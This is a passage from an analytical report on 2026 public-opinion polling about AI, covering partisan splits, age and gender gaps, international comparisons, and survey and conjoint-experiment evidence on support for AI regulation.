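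Despite these problems, the result for OpenAI agrees with Pew's on companies in general, even though the two polls used different kinds of sample and asked different questions. Well-liked companies were not becoming more divisive, as the average party gap for the ten highest-rated fell from 2.55 points to 2.3 in a year, according to The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026).

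Separate Harris polls in the spring of 2026 found that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the past year. These figures are surprisingly high, given that Pew found the share of adults excited about AI stayed at about a tenth during that period. However, someone can become more positive and still be mostly worried, and the figures don't show how many people became more negative.

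### Which party people trust on AI

Neither party has a clear lead on AI, and many people trust neither.

| Poll in 2026 | Republicans | Democrats | Neither | Both or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March | 20% | 19% | 33% | 24% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 42% | 40% | not reported | not reported |
| AP-NORC, September | 21% | 23% | 39% | nearly 20% |

In the *New York Times* and Siena figures that Rothschild reports, only 18% of voters didn't pick a party. It looks as if most people will choose one when pressed, but will say "neither" when that answer is easy to give. NBC News and AP-NORC offered that answer, and about four in ten voters or fewer named either party. In Pew's July survey, as noted earlier, 51% agreed with neither party on AI.

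In September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage, which seems to contradict the near-tie. The Siena poll had put Republicans 2 points ahead a week earlier. AP-NORC gave Democrats a 2-point lead a few days later, which suggests that any real advantage was small.

AI was the only issue in the Siena poll on which Republicans led. They trailed by 7 points on the economy and 10 on the deficit. But AP-NORC found that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 31% approved. Since only 23% trusted the Democrats more, at least 44% of adults disapproved of Trump on AI without preferring the Democrats. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that the government was letting AI companies do whatever they wanted, but she didn't think the Democrats would do better.

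Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told AP-NORC that their own party was better on AI, and roughly three in ten of each said neither party was. People who don't trust their party on an issue have less reason to adopt its position. The parties' positions are also hard to identify. Rothschild describes Democrats as lacking a unified plan and some Republicans as more cautious than Trump.

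### Use of AI at work

Democrats use AI at work more than Republicans do, even though they have less confidence in the companies that make it. In *The Politics of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bloom and Makridis (2026) use Gallup's repeated surveys of a large panel of workers. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans said they used AI frequently in their jobs. The difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant once Bloom and Makridis control for education.

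The February version of their paper, which covers 2024 and 2025, has enough detail to show why. The raw gap in frequent AI use was 4.8 points. Among the workers surveyed, 57% of Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans, and graduates were 16.2 points more likely to use AI frequently than people who had never been to college. Multiplying the 27-point difference in degrees by 0.162 gives 4.4 points. Republicans were more likely to have some college education without a degree (30% against 23%), and this group also uses AI somewhat more than people who never went to college, which lowers the estimate by about 0.4. Education therefore accounts for about 4 of the 4.8 points, and the remaining 0.8 could be chance.

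When Bloom and Makridis also controlled for age, occupation, industry and other characteristics, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely than similar Republicans to use AI frequently. This would be consistent with distrust slightly discouraging use, but the difference is small and appears only after many adjustments. The study covers workers aged 25 to 65 and excludes people who always called themselves independents, who may be the least partisan.

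Through 2025, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought it at least somewhat likely that they would lose their job to technology within five years. By the first quarter of 2026, the gap between the parties had grown to 4.2 points. Harris found a similar difference that spring, when 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages.

Democrats may have more to fear from AI because their jobs are more exposed to it. In *The political geography of AI exposure*, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) found that 62 of the 100 most exposed counties voted Democratic in 2024, although most American counties vote Republican. They attribute this to the kinds of jobs people do there. But the difference in exposure between the parties changed little while opinion was shifting. On the 0-to-1 index Bloom and Makridis use, Democrats' occupations scored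 0.022 higher than Republicans' in mid-2024 and 0.026 higher at the end of 2025. A difference that stable can't by itself produce a new gap in fear, let alone reverse the parties' views of government. It could contribute if people in exposed jobs became more worried as AI improved.

### Polarised, polarising or neither

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) conclude in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* that AI "is not a polarized issue". They surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and published the report at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in June 2026. In the survey, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society, while 27.1% of Democrats and 29.0% of Republicans thought it very or extremely beneficial. Independents were the least likely to think it that beneficial, at 20.0%.

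Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support federal funding for AI research (54.3% to 44.6%). This gap may reflect views on government funding of science as much as views on AI. The survey closely matches Pew's June 2025 finding that the parties were about equally concerned about AI, but it is too old to establish where they stood in late 2026.

PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study which found that people who are optimistic about AI tend to favour programmes that help workers adapt, such as retraining, and that opinions on AI line up with people's existing political preferences. This conclusion is nearly the opposite of the one above, but both can be right. Republicans and Democrats may see equal risks in AI and still want different responses from the government, because they already disagreed about government.

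"Polarised" is too strong for the evidence as a whole if it means that most Democrats and most Republicans are on opposite sides. In late September 2026, after weeks of partisan argument, 54% of Republicans still said AI was developing too fast. In February, 53% of them had little or no confidence in AI companies. Opinion is polarising on trust in companies, where the gap between the parties grew from 1 point to 12 between two Pew polls that asked the same question. It is probably polarising on the pace of development too, though that conclusion depends on comparing different pollsters.

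The gap between the parties in confidence in government changed direction and ended up slightly smaller. The gap in general concern about AI had closed by 2025. "Polarised" is therefore the wrong word for either trend. A party breakdown of Pew's concern question for 2026 would show whether the gap in concern has reopened with Democrats more worried.

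## Polls by age, gender, work and country

American opinion on AI has shifted by age as well as by party. In 2024 older adults were still far more worried than young ones, but by June 2026 concern was more common among adults under 30 than among those aged 50 to 64. The table gives the share of each age group who told Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
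|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern rose in every age group when chatbots became headline news. After 2023 it rose another 13 points among under-30s and fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, so the national figure hardly moved. These changes are too large to be chance, since the margin of error for under-30s would be about 5 points even if Pew's June sample included only 450 of them.

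The membership of each age group also changes. Between 2023 and 2026, people who had been 62 to 64 left the 50–64 group, and people who had been 47 to 49 joined it from a younger group that was 11 points less concerned. Replacing a fifth of the members this way would lower concern by about 2 points, so most of the 12-point fall came from people becoming less worried.

It isn't clear why people aged 50 to 64 became less concerned. They lean Republican, and Republican concern eased over part of the same period, but over-65s also lean Republican and their concern barely changed. Familiarity might also explain it, because chatbot use among people aged 50 to 64 rose from 25% to 42% in two years. But use rose even more among people aged 30 to 49, who became slightly more concerned.

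### Heavy use and distrust among young adults

Young adults are more likely than older people to use AI and to expect it to harm society. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports that 66% of under-30s use chatbots, compared with 23% of over-65s. About half of under-30s (48%) expect AI to have a negative impact on society, compared with 35% of over-65s. Part of this gap exists because more older people are unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, the figures are about 52% and 44%.

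Which generation looks most worried depends on the question. The over-65s are the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, but the least likely to predict that AI will harm society. In every age group, between 61% and 65% agree that AI is advancing too quickly.

Concern about jobs is the most obvious explanation for the change among young people. The share of under-30s expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, the largest rise of any age group. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) points to alarming headlines, and notes that remote work and employers' reluctance to train beginners may be doing more than AI to hold down hiring of young office workers. Graduates who can't find a job may blame AI whether or not it is the main cause.

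But people aged 30 to 64 are just as likely to expect fewer jobs, and they are less concerned overall. If jobs are the reason, it must be because young people have more of their careers to lose. Two comparisons fit this. American teenagers, most of whom aren't yet looking for a career, are fairly hopeful. eWeek's *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows* reports that 36% expect AI to be good for them personally and 15% expect it to be bad. In China, S&P Global (2026) found that only 9% of people aged 18 to 24 strongly agreed that AI might threaten their jobs. Young Chinese adults felt less threatened than young Americans, while older Chinese adults felt more threatened than older Americans, so youth alone doesn't produce the fear.

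Experience with the tools may also matter. About 30% of chatbot users under 30 told Pew that chatbots hurt their creativity (a fifth of all under-30s), compared with about 9% of users over 65. The South African technology site Stuff describes a survey of young Africans in which those who used AI more often appeared more worried, with daily users especially concerned about who owns their data. Frequent users may notice problems that others miss, or they may be better informed about the arguments.

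The young people who use AI may not be the same ones who worry about it. If 66% use chatbots and 55% are mainly concerned, the overlap could be anywhere from 21% to 55% of the age group, which means that between about a third and five-sixths of young users could be mainly concerned. Pew could narrow this range by publishing separate concern figures for young users and non-users.

The figures also don't show that enthusiasts became disillusioned, because the members of the age group have changed. Today's 18-year-olds were 13 when Pew began asking. Since 2024, however, only a sixth of the group has been replaced. If the people who left were typical, replacement could explain at most 10 points of the 16-point rise in concern, even if every newcomer were mainly concerned, so at least some young adults must have changed their minds.

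### Men and women

American women have nearly caught up with men in using chatbots but remain less hopeful about AI. According to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), 39% of men and 28% of women had used a chatbot in 2024. In February 2026, 50% of men and 47% of women said they used one. In the 2026 survey, 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly.

Men and women differed more in whether they expected AI to do good than in whether they expected it to do harm. Men were twice as likely as women to expect AI to be good for society (22% against 11%), while 36% of men and 43% of women expected it to be bad. The pattern was similar for people's own lives: 29% of men and 17% of women expected to benefit, while 27% of men and 33% of women expected to suffer.

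Pew's figures allow a rough test of three explanations for why women are warier of AI than men. The difference in attitudes has outlasted the difference in who has tried AI, which counts against the explanation that women are warier because fewer of them have tried it. Men do still use chatbots more often, with 27% using them daily compared with 20% of women.

Another possible explanation for the gender gap in views of AI is that women know less about it. 41% of women have heard a lot about AI, compared with 55% of men. But Pew notes that surveys of AI experts show a similar gender gap, which a lack of information wouldn't explain.

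The third explanation, that women get less out of the tools, fits better. About 70% of men who use chatbots say chatbots help their productivity, compared with about 53% of women who use them. The Persistent's *The AI Gender Gap Is Narrowing* also describes remaining gaps in confidence, trust and perceived value. The difference in benefit could come from the jobs men and women do, or from men being readier to report success. Pew compares men and women one question at a time, so it can't show how large the gap would be between a man and a woman with the same job and habits.

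Age and gender also affect how people respond to one of the main arguments against safety rules, that they would let China win. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 26% of under-30s think it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 56% of over-65s. That 30-point gap is wider than those between Republicans and Democrats (54% and 34%) and between men and women (50% and 36%). The argument is therefore likely to be least effective with under-30s, the age group whose concern is rising fastest.

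### Workers, employers and experts

Employers in Britain see clearer benefits from AI than workers do. Researchers at King's College London found that 86% of employers had seen at least modest improvements in productivity, while 47% of workers who use AI said it made no real difference to how well they did their job. The two groups answered different questions. Employers can also gain from AI by employing fewer people, and 22% of those in the study had already made roles redundant or reduced hiring because of it.

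Employers were nearly as likely as workers to worry about the economic effects of job losses from AI (64% against 69%), according to a report carried by Newswav. University students were more likely than the public to expect job losses fast enough to cause civil unrest (34% against 22%). The samples were 2,000 members of the public, 1,000 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 500 employers.

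In a European Commission survey of 18 countries described by The Next Web (2026), fear of losing work to AI was highest among younger, poorer and less educated people. In Pew's June survey, Americans with a bachelor's degree were more likely than those without one to think American leadership in AI important (50% against 39%), but also more likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries (62% against 46%).

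People who work in technology are much more optimistic than the American public about AI's effect on work. ISCA, an accountants' institute in Singapore, summarises a 2026 Stanford survey in which 73% of American technology practitioners expected AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs. This is compatible with the public's expectation of fewer jobs, since AI could improve the jobs that remain. Practitioners know more about AI, but they also chose to work with it and many earn their living from it, so the gap doesn't prove that the public is misinformed. "Practitioner" is a broad category, and the scientists who warn of catastrophe may be a small part of it.

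### Political values in Britain

American polls usually compare parties, but *British Social Attitudes*, a long-running series of surveys and reports, measures political values directly. In its 42nd edition, *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) placed people on two scales based on their agreement with a standard set of statements. One scale runs from left to right, and the other from libertarian (here, favouring personal freedom) to authoritarian (favouring order). The paper then compared the third of people at each end, about 1,080 in each group.

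Respondents rated how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses of AI. Sippy and colleagues subtracted each person's concern score from their benefit score, giving a net benefit between −3 and +3. The table gives the averages.

| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
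| Large language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Assessing loan repayment risk | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Deciding welfare eligibility | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

People on the right were more positive about almost every use of AI, but the gap was large only for policing, welfare and loans, where AI helps an institution make a judgement about someone. Left and right were almost equally positive about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The left scored lower mostly because they were more concerned, rather than because they saw less benefit. For example, 63% of people on the left worried that facial recognition would lead to false accusations, compared with 45% on the right, and 62% worried that robotic carers would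 lead to job losses, compared with 44%.

Differences by race also depended on the kind of AI, so a single question about "AI" would have hidden them. In Britain 57% of Black people were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the whole public, and there is evidence that such systems are biased against ethnic minorities. But after Sippy and colleagues controlled for politics, income, age, education and digital skills, Black respondents rated large language models 0.69 points higher than people who were neither Black nor Asian.

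There was much less political disagreement about regulation. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 76% of the left and 70% of the right chose laws that prohibit some uses and guide the rest, as did 77% of libertarians and 67% of authoritarians. Among the whole public, 72% chose such laws, up from 62% in the previous survey. This is weaker than direct support for a law, because people give up nothing by ticking the box and there is no particular rule in the question. The figures also leave out people who want strict laws but would remain uncomfortable with AI whatever Parliament did.

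Sippy and colleagues conclude that income and digital skills predict who chooses laws better than politics does. In their model, a household income above £1,500 a month has a coefficient of 0.52, which means the odds of choosing laws are about 68% higher for people above that line (e^0.52 ≈ 1.68). If 70% of poorer people chose laws, about 80% of otherwise similar richer people would.

Moving one point towards the authoritarian end of the political scale lowers the odds by about a fifth (a coefficient of −0.21). But income has only two categories in the model, while people can differ by more than one point on the political scale. A two-point difference gives −0.42, nearly as large as the coefficient for income, so the case that politics matters less than income is weaker than it looks.

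People on low incomes were more concerned about all eight uses of AI but less likely to say that laws would make them comfortable, which suggests that distrust of AI does not necessarily lead to trust in regulation.

In Britain, as in America in 2026 but not in 2021, the right is less worried about AI than the left. Some earlier American research cited by Sippy and colleagues found that conservatives saw AI as risky but opposed oversight of it, whereas the British right sees less risk and largely welcomes rules. These scales measure values rather than party loyalty, so they can't show whether Conservative or Labour voters would follow their leaders on AI, or whether their confidence in regulators changes with the government.

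### Where concern is low

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers to Pew's question about concern and excitement over AI in 25 countries. A median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. About half of adults were more concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. That share was lowest in South Korea (16%) and India (19%), according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact*.

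Pew expanded the study to 37 countries in 2026 and questioned more than 50,000 people between February and June, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). A Russian news report, APN's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), gives results by country. The share of people who were mainly concerned was highest in Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (both 52%) and Canada (50%). Excitement was more common than concern in Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh. In Bangladesh, however, only 10% were mainly excited and even fewer were mainly concerned, so more than 80% must have felt both equally or given no answer, which is closer to having no settled view than to optimism.

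Gallup's results from the same year look quite different. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), also describes high levels of worry in Western countries. Results from the market research firm Ipsos fall between the two. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal worldwide and that the same people often felt both.

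Roser (2026) compared five US surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. In global polls, the wording of the question can reverse the overall result, so the ranking of countries within one survey is a safer guide than any claim that "the world" is optimistic or afraid.

### Why countries differ

National income is the best-supported explanation for differences in concern between countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries, and Economics Observatory found the same tendency in Pew's 2025 data. But South Korea and Israel are rich and relatively unworried, while Brazil is much poorer than either and about as worried as the United States. Income also can't explain why YouGov found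 English-speaking countries more negative about AI than Western European countries with similar living standards. Shared news coverage might explain this, though nobody has tested it.

People in richer countries have also heard more about AI. In 2025, 47% of Americans had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 12% of Kenyans, and someone who knows little about AI has less reason to fear it. Within countries, however, people who have heard more are often more enthusiastic, so the pattern among countries can't be used to infer how knowledge affects a person. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot, 39% were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

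In several countries, concern about AI was lower where trust in government was higher. In India, 89% trusted their country to regulate AI and few were mainly concerned, while in Greece 22% trusted theirs and about half were mainly concerned. Australia is an exception, because about two-thirds of Australians trusted their country to regulate AI but concern was among the highest in the survey. In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their government to regulate it more than people who were mainly concerned did, but people who are generally trusting might be both excited about AI and confident in their government. Poushter and colleagues also found that supporters of the governing party had more trust in most countries. Because this pattern appears under many different governments, it strengthens the case that American views of AI regulation depend partly on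 who is president.

Expected economic gains don't fully explain how people in different countries feel about AI. Nigerians were almost evenly divided on whether AI would create or destroy jobs (27% to 26%), which fits their optimism. But in South Korea 76% expected AI to cut jobs, tied with Australia for the highest share in the 2026 survey, and 54% expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor, the highest share of any country surveyed. South Koreans were still more often excited than concerned. They may expect the country to benefit even if many workers lose out, or may think it must not fall behind in AI.

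Survey methods account for an unknown part of these differences. In 2025 Pew interviewed people by telephone in most rich countries and face to face in most poorer ones, so the effect of national income is hard to separate from the effect of having an interviewer in the room. People could answer online only in Australia and the United States, both near the top for concern, and there is less pressure to sound positive online. Survey method can't explain all the differences, because Brazilians answered face to face and were very concerned, while South Koreans answered by telephone and were not. The translated words for "concerned" and "excited" may also be stronger in some languages than in others.

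*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) covers 29 countries. The share of people worried about AI taking over many human jobs ranged from 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines, with the United States at 68%. But the fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, a period that includes the sharp rise in American concern in 2023, so two countries surveyed three years apart may differ only because of the date.

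Bautista and colleagues also found that differences between countries account for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes, which sounds as if nationality hardly matters. For the kind of model they used, the standard formula for this share is

σ² / (σ² + π²/3)

where σ² is the variance between countries, measured in log-odds, and π²/3 (about 3.29) is the variance the model assumes between individuals. A share of 6% gives σ² of about 0.21, and so a standard deviation of 0.46. If 60% of people are worried in an average country, about 70% would be worried in a country one standard deviation above it and 49% in a country one below. National differences can therefore be large even though people within each country disagree far more.

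Comparing a country with its own past avoids many of these problems if the pollster keeps the question and method the same. APN reports that in Pew's surveys, young people have driven recent rises in concern, most noticeably in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Older people are still more worried than young people in most countries, though this recently stopped being true in the United States.

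## Surveys and choice experiments on AI safety rules

Most people who are wary of AI say they want it regulated, but many of them doubt the organisations that would write and enforce the rules. A review by Dreksler and colleagues found general support for regulating AI, low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and often not much more trust in governments. The review also drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. The vast majority of the questions asked what people believe about AI, rather than what they feel or do. So researchers know much more about whether people approve of rules than about what people would do to get them.

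### Direct questions about regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 American citizens in February and March 2026. In it, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said it had done too much. The share who said "too little" was 83% among people who thought AI's impact on the country would be very negative and 43% among those who thought it would be very positive.

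The centre, part of the University of Pennsylvania, asked the question again that summer, mostly to the same people. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* gives the new figure as 68%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The centre calls the demand for regulation bipartisan, and majorities of both parties say the government has done "too little", but Democrats are much more likely to say so. Annenberg's topline report gives 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans in the spring, and 80% and 58% in the summer. The spring gap of 24 points has a margin of error of about 7 points after allowing for weighting. Few people in either party thought the government had done too much (9% of Democrats and 7% of Republicans), but 38% of Republicans said it had done "about the right amount", compared with 13% of Democrats.

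As with Pew's questions about confidence, some of this gap probably reflects feelings about President Trump, because Annenberg asked what "the government" has done. Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, which shows how strongly party affects answers to questions that involve the president.

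The parties agree more when asked about goals. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting American workers. Only about half gave that much importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

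Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to human control, workers and innovation. Democrats more often stressed limiting environmental harm, while Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with other countries. These differences matter because the goals can conflict. If a testing rule delayed American models by six months, voters who agreed on human control would have to decide how much Chinese progress to accept in exchange for the testing.

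"Human control" can also mean several things, and the poll can't distinguish between them. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *The Terminator*. A requirement to keep a driver in the cab would address the first concern, while a limit on how capable AI may become would address the second.

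### How questions can overstate support

A poll taken two weeks before Annenberg's summer survey found much less demand for regulation. Columbia Gorge News reports that 45% of registered voters in that poll said there was too little government regulation of AI, 23% said the amount was about right and 13% said there was too much. About 19% gave no opinion, compared with 1% in Annenberg's survey. Among those who did give one, 56% said "too little" in the earlier poll and 69% in Annenberg's. Differences in how easily people could avoid answering might therefore explain about two-fifths of the 23-point gap between the polls. Some apparent supporters of regulation would probably have said they didn't know if the pollster had made that easier.

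It is also easy for people to express support when they don't have to give anything up for it. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. They may be sincere, but few voters named AI in Pew's open question two months later, so this sense of urgency seems to have little effect on what people want from candidates.

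People may even agree with proposals that contradict each other. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy organisation, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it is proved safe. At least a third must therefore have supported both. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% also supported unrestricted development. Survey researchers use the term "acquiescence" for this tendency to agree with whatever is proposed.

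Asking people to choose between two policies reduces their tendency to agree with whatever is proposed, but the result then depends on which alternative the pollster offers. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much the choice of alternative can matter. In June 2026, the institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters from volunteer panels to choose between pairs of policies.

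| Choice offered | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review of models | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

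A ban had 63% support among voters when the only alternative was no regulation, but 21% when they could choose mandatory standards instead. Most of those who chose the ban over no regulation seem to have wanted some kind of restriction, and the ban was the only one offered. Supporters and opponents of a ban could each truthfully cite the figure that suits them.

The wording also favoured standards. The institute described them as preventing people from using AI to make biological weapons and preventing AI from evading human control, but described "no regulation" as leaving users responsible for any illegal activity. Across eight differently worded questions, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%. The poll's highest figure, 86%, was for a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. The institute asked people only to agree or disagree with this, without explaining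 how the switch would work or who would control it.

Democrats and Republicans were only 5 points apart on both the off switch (88% and 83%) and mandatory standards (82% and 77%), much smaller gaps than Annenberg found. The institute asked about proposals, while Annenberg asked about the government's record, so the contrast supports the idea that Annenberg's question partly measured opinions of the administration. But the two polls used different kinds of sample, so wording may not explain all of the difference.

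### How a choice experiment works

A conjoint experiment makes people weigh one feature of a policy against others. It usually works like this:

1. The researcher lists the features a rule might have, such as who enforces it, and two or more options for each.
2. A computer assembles two possible rules by choosing an option for each feature at random.
3. The respondent reads the two packages side by side and chooses one.
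4. The respondent repeats the task several times with new packages.

Because the computer chooses each package's features at random, packages that require safety testing are otherwise the same, on average, as packages that leave it voluntary. If people choose the packages with required testing more often, the requirement must be the reason.

The usual measure of a feature's influence is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). To compare option *b* with option *a*, the researcher takes the share of packages with *b* that people chose and subtracts the share of packages with *a* that they chose, averaging over all combinations of the other features:

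AMCE = average over *r* of [P(chosen | *b*, *r*) − P(chosen | *a*, *r*)]

Here *r* is one combination of the other features, and P is the probability that a respondent chooses the package. Suppose a pollster asks about laws with two features, testing and enforcement. The following results are invented.

| Share of packages chosen | Federal agency enforces | Industry body enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | 45% | 35% |
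| Mandatory testing | 69% | 51% |

Mandatory testing adds 24 points when a federal agency enforces the law and 16 points when an industry body does. The AMCE of mandatory testing is the average of the two, 20 points. Federal enforcement adds 10 points when testing is voluntary and 18 when it is mandatory, so its AMCE is 14 points.

An AMCE combines how many people prefer a feature with how much they care about it, so a positive AMCE doesn't prove that most people prefer the feature. In another invented case, 40 of 100 respondents always choose the package with mandatory testing. The other 60 slightly prefer voluntary testing but care more about enforcement, so they consider testing only when the same body enforces both packages.

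In half of the pairs where the two packages differ on testing, both have the same enforcer. The 60 who prefer voluntary testing choose it in those pairs. In the other half, they decide by enforcer, so they choose the package with mandatory testing half the time by chance. They therefore choose mandatory testing in a quarter of these pairs overall, which adds 15 percentage points to the 40 from its firm supporters. In total, respondents choose mandatory testing 55% of the time, even though 60% of them prefer voluntary testing.

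Conjoint experiments also can't show whether anyone would vote or campaign for the winning package, and they leave out anything the researcher didn't list, such as the cost of a rule or the politician who proposed it.

### Preferences for rules in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their packages had three features, each with two options:

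- the purpose of the regulation, either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation in AI
- who develops it, either government authorities or technology firms
- the level at which it applies, either national or international

Each person judged nine pairs of packages, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short account of the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

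Safety had the largest effect. Across the seven countries, people chose safety packages 12 percentage points more often than innovation packages. They also favoured government authorities over technology firms, and international rules over national ones, by about 3 points each.

The 12-point figure understates the preference for safety over innovation because it includes the roughly 43% of pairs in which both packages had the same purpose. Dividing 12 by the remaining 0.57 gives a gap of about 21 points in pairs where the purposes differed. In those pairs, people chose the safety package about 61% of the time and the innovation package about 39%. The same calculation for the other two features gives a split of roughly 53% to 47%. People do prefer safety, but by much less than the eight-in-ten majorities in direct questions might suggest.

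Opinion varied less between countries on the purpose of regulation than on who should make the rules. The table also gives average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Agreement that AI needs regulation | Preference for safety | Preferred rule-maker | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Not clear | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Strong | Government | International |
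| United States | 5.40 | Strong | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Weaker | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Weaker | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Modest | No clear preference | International |

People in the two leading AI powers did not prefer international rules, although an international agreement would achieve little without those two countries. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this result with research on trade, where people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position. The result also fits the AP-NORC finding that Americans disagree about how much competition with China should matter. Overall, the preference for international rules was strongest for military AI. For AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference between rules made by governments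 and rules made by companies.

The results for India and South Africa are less precise than samples of about 2,000 suggest. Few people with little education joined the panels there, so some respondents count 16 or 17 times as much as the average person. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted people who would provide the same information is the sample size divided by one plus the variance of the weights. For India that gives

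2,060 / (1 + 2.39²) ≈ 307

With so little information, "no clear preference" may mean only that the study couldn't detect one. In the unweighted results, Indians do prefer government authorities to firms.

The same survey allows a rough test of whether distrust turns into support for regulation. People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly that it needs regulation and more strongly preferred safety over innovation. People who knew more about AI also wanted regulation more. But neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government predicted support for regulation. The results suggest that this support depends more on fear of what AI will do than on distrust of the people in charge of it.

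However, Lundgren and Tallberg's method may understate the influence of distrust. Their model compares people who see the same level of risk in AI. If distrust of the firms that make AI leads people to see it as risky, holding perceived risk constant removes that effect from the estimate. The analysis also combines seven countries, so it could miss a link that exists only in America.

Left-right ideology did not affect which packages people chose. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology by asking about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government, so the result doesn't show how Republicans and Democrats would react to a package linked to a party leader. The experiment also didn't offer a no-regulation option, but respondents rated even the less popular options above the middle of the scale, which suggests that most of them would accept some kind of rule.

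Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasises innovation and leaves much to the market, does not match what Americans want. Their evidence is good on safety and the role of government but weak on international rules, because Americans had no clear preference about them.

### Who gets hurt, and how strict the rules should be

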